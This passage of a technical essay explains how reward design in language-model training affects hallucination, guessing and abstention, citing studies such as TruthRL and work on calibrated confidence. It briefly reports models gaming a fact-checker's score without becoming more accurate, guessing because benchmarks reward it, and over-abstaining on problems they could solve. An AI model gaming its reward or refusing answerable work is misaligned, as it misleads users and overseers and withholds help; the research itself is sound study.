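$z$ is a passage of pre-training text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. This is a form of replay, the technique that partly protected old facts in Zucchet and colleagues' small network. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model worked less well. When the researchers measured the 1.3-billion-parameter model's distance from GPT-3 itself and raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, the scores still didn't fully recover.

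Some of InstructGPT's drop under reinforcement learning may come from a change in answer format rather than a loss of skill. Its reward model scored replies on general approval, which can favor a conversational reply where a benchmark expects a few words from the passage. This may explain why the result differs from that of *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and preserved other skills well.

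These benchmarks test skills more than stored facts, and the pooled scores for InstructGPT, OLMo and FLAME can't show whether a fact that disappeared during SFT came back later.

Preference training could in principle restore some facts that a model lost during fine-tuning on demonstrations. If the model now says that Milan is in Greece but still says "Italy" in three samples out of ten, raters have a correct answer to prefer, and a small amount of training may be enough to restore it. But raters would have to notice the mistake, and far more people know which country Milan is in than know the date of a village chapel.

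## Do rewards for true answers and for admitting ignorance work better?

Rewards that penalize wrong answers but not abstention reduce false claims more reliably than imitation or general preference training does. On short questions, most of the improvement comes from the model abstaining where it used to guess wrong. In long answers, one model also learned to make more true claims. But a reward that counts only right answers can increase guessing, and all of these rewards require some way to check facts.

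### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p), \qquad \text{which is positive only if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The last column applies this to the village chapel, where the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right.

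| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for guessing "1887" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | above 33% | +0.1 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.2 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.4 |
| 9 | above 90% | −5.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ can set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$, or leave the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user chooses $t$ and abstaining earns $2t-1$, which gives the same threshold.

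The threshold applies to each answer separately, so overall accuracy should be higher than the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that accuracy on the attempted questions equals the average chance of being right on them. If those chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, accuracy is 75%.

### Why tests may keep models guessing

OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training produces false statements and that later training fails to remove them because of how developers grade models.

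The pre-training argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to tell them apart. If $e$ is the error rate on this test, the share of false statements the model generates is at least

$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly make. For birthdays the second term is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the model and its training text in the total probability of the statements to which the model assigns high probability.

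Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

The bound doesn't make false statements inevitable. A model that always says "I don't know" makes none, but its output differs greatly from the training text, so $\delta$ is large. Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small because it rewards matching the text. Later training doesn't have to keep $\delta$ small, and co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk on the paper that this training could in principle reduce these errors to zero.

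Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the errors that remain. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests state a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

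The paper explains the incentive that tests create, but it doesn't report a training experiment. A benchmark can affect a model only if developers train on similar scores or use the benchmark to choose between models. Better scoring also can't help a model that can't estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error and the many ways of hedging. Still, reinforcement learning often uses the same all-or-nothing scoring, so researchers can test its effect directly.

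### Training that rewards only right answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a problem missing a key number.

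Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. Refusals became rarer in all four models, though they averaged 20% or less even before training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The three larger models refused 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest refused only 4%, and learned to refuse only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. On ordinary mathematics tests, most accuracy losses were 5 percentage points or less, but they reached 10 points on a set of only 40 problems.

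This reward mainly teaches a model to spot unanswerable problems. If $u$ is the chance that a problem has no answer and $p$ is the chance of solving it if it does, the expected reward is $(1-u)p$ for answering and $u$ for refusing. When the model is sure that a problem is answerable, $u$ is zero, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than refusing. When it can't tell, it should refuse if $p$ is below $u/(1-u)$. This threshold is 11% when a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and 100% when half are, which may be why a half-and-half mixture lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%.

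Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because the training also carried over to general questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model would still answer general questions that have known answers, such as what the capital of Australia is.

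Models trained to reason at length before answering can also make more false claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two such models with similar models that lacked this training, using six tests that call for long factual answers. A search-based checker found support for 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% of those made by DeepSeek-V3. They suspect that the training concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected facts. Reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect, since OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, especially when reasoning.

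### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty more directly in *TruthRL*. They trained assistants on questions from one factual benchmark, CRAG, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a comparison run, abstaining also scored −1. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

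| Training | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Abstained, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
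| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scores 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The last two rows support Kalai's account of incentives. They differ only in the score for abstaining, yet the model almost never abstained in one case and abstained on nearly half of the from-memory questions in the other.

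Without documents, scoring abstentions as neutral cut wrong answers by about 33 points from the starting model, while right answers fell by 1. The model didn't learn more facts, and almost all of the improvement came from abstaining instead of guessing. With documents, right answers rose by nearly 7 points, so about a fifth of the reduction in errors came from better use of the sources. The model trained to answer everything got even more questions right, but its error rate was about 29 points higher.

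SFT on true answers gave the worst results when the model answered from memory, as expected from the arguments about imitation. But missing knowledge may not be the only cause. The same model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, which suggests that it had also stopped working through problems.

The school mathematics test also shows a weakness of teaching abstention through demonstrations alone. The model trained with matched "I don't know" answers refused 91% of the problems, although the original assistant could solve most of them. The model trained with the neutral score for abstaining refused fewer than 3% and got 84.6% right.

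Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so training makes the right answers and the abstentions more likely. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and training makes abstention less likely. The model therefore learns the 50% rule from its own right and wrong answers, without anyone labeling what it knows.

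Changing the reward for abstention moves the threshold. These are the model's results on CRAG with documents, in percent.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | above 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | above 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | above 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The third row has 6.1 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the second, and 3.6 fewer wrong ones. That result is better if an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but worse if they matter equally.

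Training can also make a model abstain too often. In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores above average. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what a model learns about abstention, and that fixed rewards can lead it to abstain too much early in training and never recover. Once the model abstains in every sample, all the rewards are equal, so training has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses the same kind of collapse. Wei and colleagues' model avoided this collapse, so the risk probably depends on how often the model is right at the start of training.

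A fixed penalty also sets the same confidence threshold for answering for every user. One method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a model to estimate its chance of being right and abstain when the estimate falls below a level the user sets. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

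### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. If the model states confidence $q$, it earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward works out as

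$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The first term grows with the answer's chance of being right, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence matches that chance. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating that answer's actual chance of being right. If 1887 has a 40% chance of being right, "1887, with 40% confidence" earns 0.16 on average, while "1887, with 90% confidence" earns −0.09.

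*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains why the choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also favors honest probabilities, but it can score a deliberately false answer higher than an honest guess. Under that rule, a guess with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, would earn about −0.27 on average, while a deliberately false answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The squared penalty avoids this because an honest guess never earns less than zero on average.

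Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward substantially improved it and kept accuracy high. A model trained with their reward can still give wrong answers, but the reader has a better idea of which ones to check. The training isn't meant to make the model abstain.

### Long answers

A biography may contain thirty true claims and ten false ones, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Tian and colleagues in 2023, and later FLAME in part of its preference training, used automatic fact-checkers to pair more accurate answers with less accurate ones for DPO. These pairs are fixed before training, so they aren't updated as the model's answers change.

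Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to score new answers as the model wrote them. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts. SFT on the most accurate answer to each prompt taught it to reason before answering. For the next stage, a checker called VeriScore split each new answer into claims and looked for supporting evidence through Google Search. The reward was

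$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that the search results supported. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third overall quality and relevance, which another model judged. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's (%) |
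|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50 |
| SFT on its own most accurate answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on accuracy | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

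SFT improved accuracy partly by making the model say less. Reinforcement learning on accuracy and relevance did more. It cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and raised supported ones by 23%. The training scored the model's own answers and gave it no reference texts to copy, so the model probably got better at recalling facts or choosing what to say. It is unlikely to have learned many new facts.

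Some of the extra true claims may be easier ones. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The run that rewarded accuracy and detail had the best factual scores in the table, but the judge preferred only 36.9% of its answers. Adding a relevance term to the reward reduced this problem, and the final judge was a different model from the one used in training. Changing the subject is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gains.

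### What these rewards depend on

Checking facts takes much more time and computing power than checking the answer to a sum. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, but used 32 graphics processors for checking alone. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human fact-checking, and did none themselves. They also used versions of VeriScore for both training and evaluation, so the model may have learned to raise its score in ways that don't make its claims more accurate.

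Developers can instead train a reward model to judge facts from memory, but its knowledge has gaps too. If it scores unfamiliar claims too highly, reinforcement learning teaches the assistant to make more of them. Kang and colleagues therefore trained "conservative" reward models, which give unfamiliar material low scores. This can discourage a model from inventing facts, though it can't supply the missing ones. The conservative reward models worked better than ordinary ones when used to train models to write biographies and plot summaries.

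Chen and colleagues' method gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a false date in a long, otherwise accurate biography can become more likely. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence, in addition to checking the final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for general quality and a penalty for excessive length, because factual accuracy alone doesn't make an answer useful.

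Goldberg's point about human raters also applies to automatic checkers, which can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. SFT on confident answers can produce such a model, as it did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where the abstention rate was zero.

Sometimes a prompt is enough to get a model to start abstaining. Llama already abstained on 15% of questions before Wei and colleagues trained it. Otherwise, the model needs some demonstrations of abstention first. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on these demonstrations can help a model abstain when it should, if developers apply it carefully. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model which questions to decline, as Schulman proposed.
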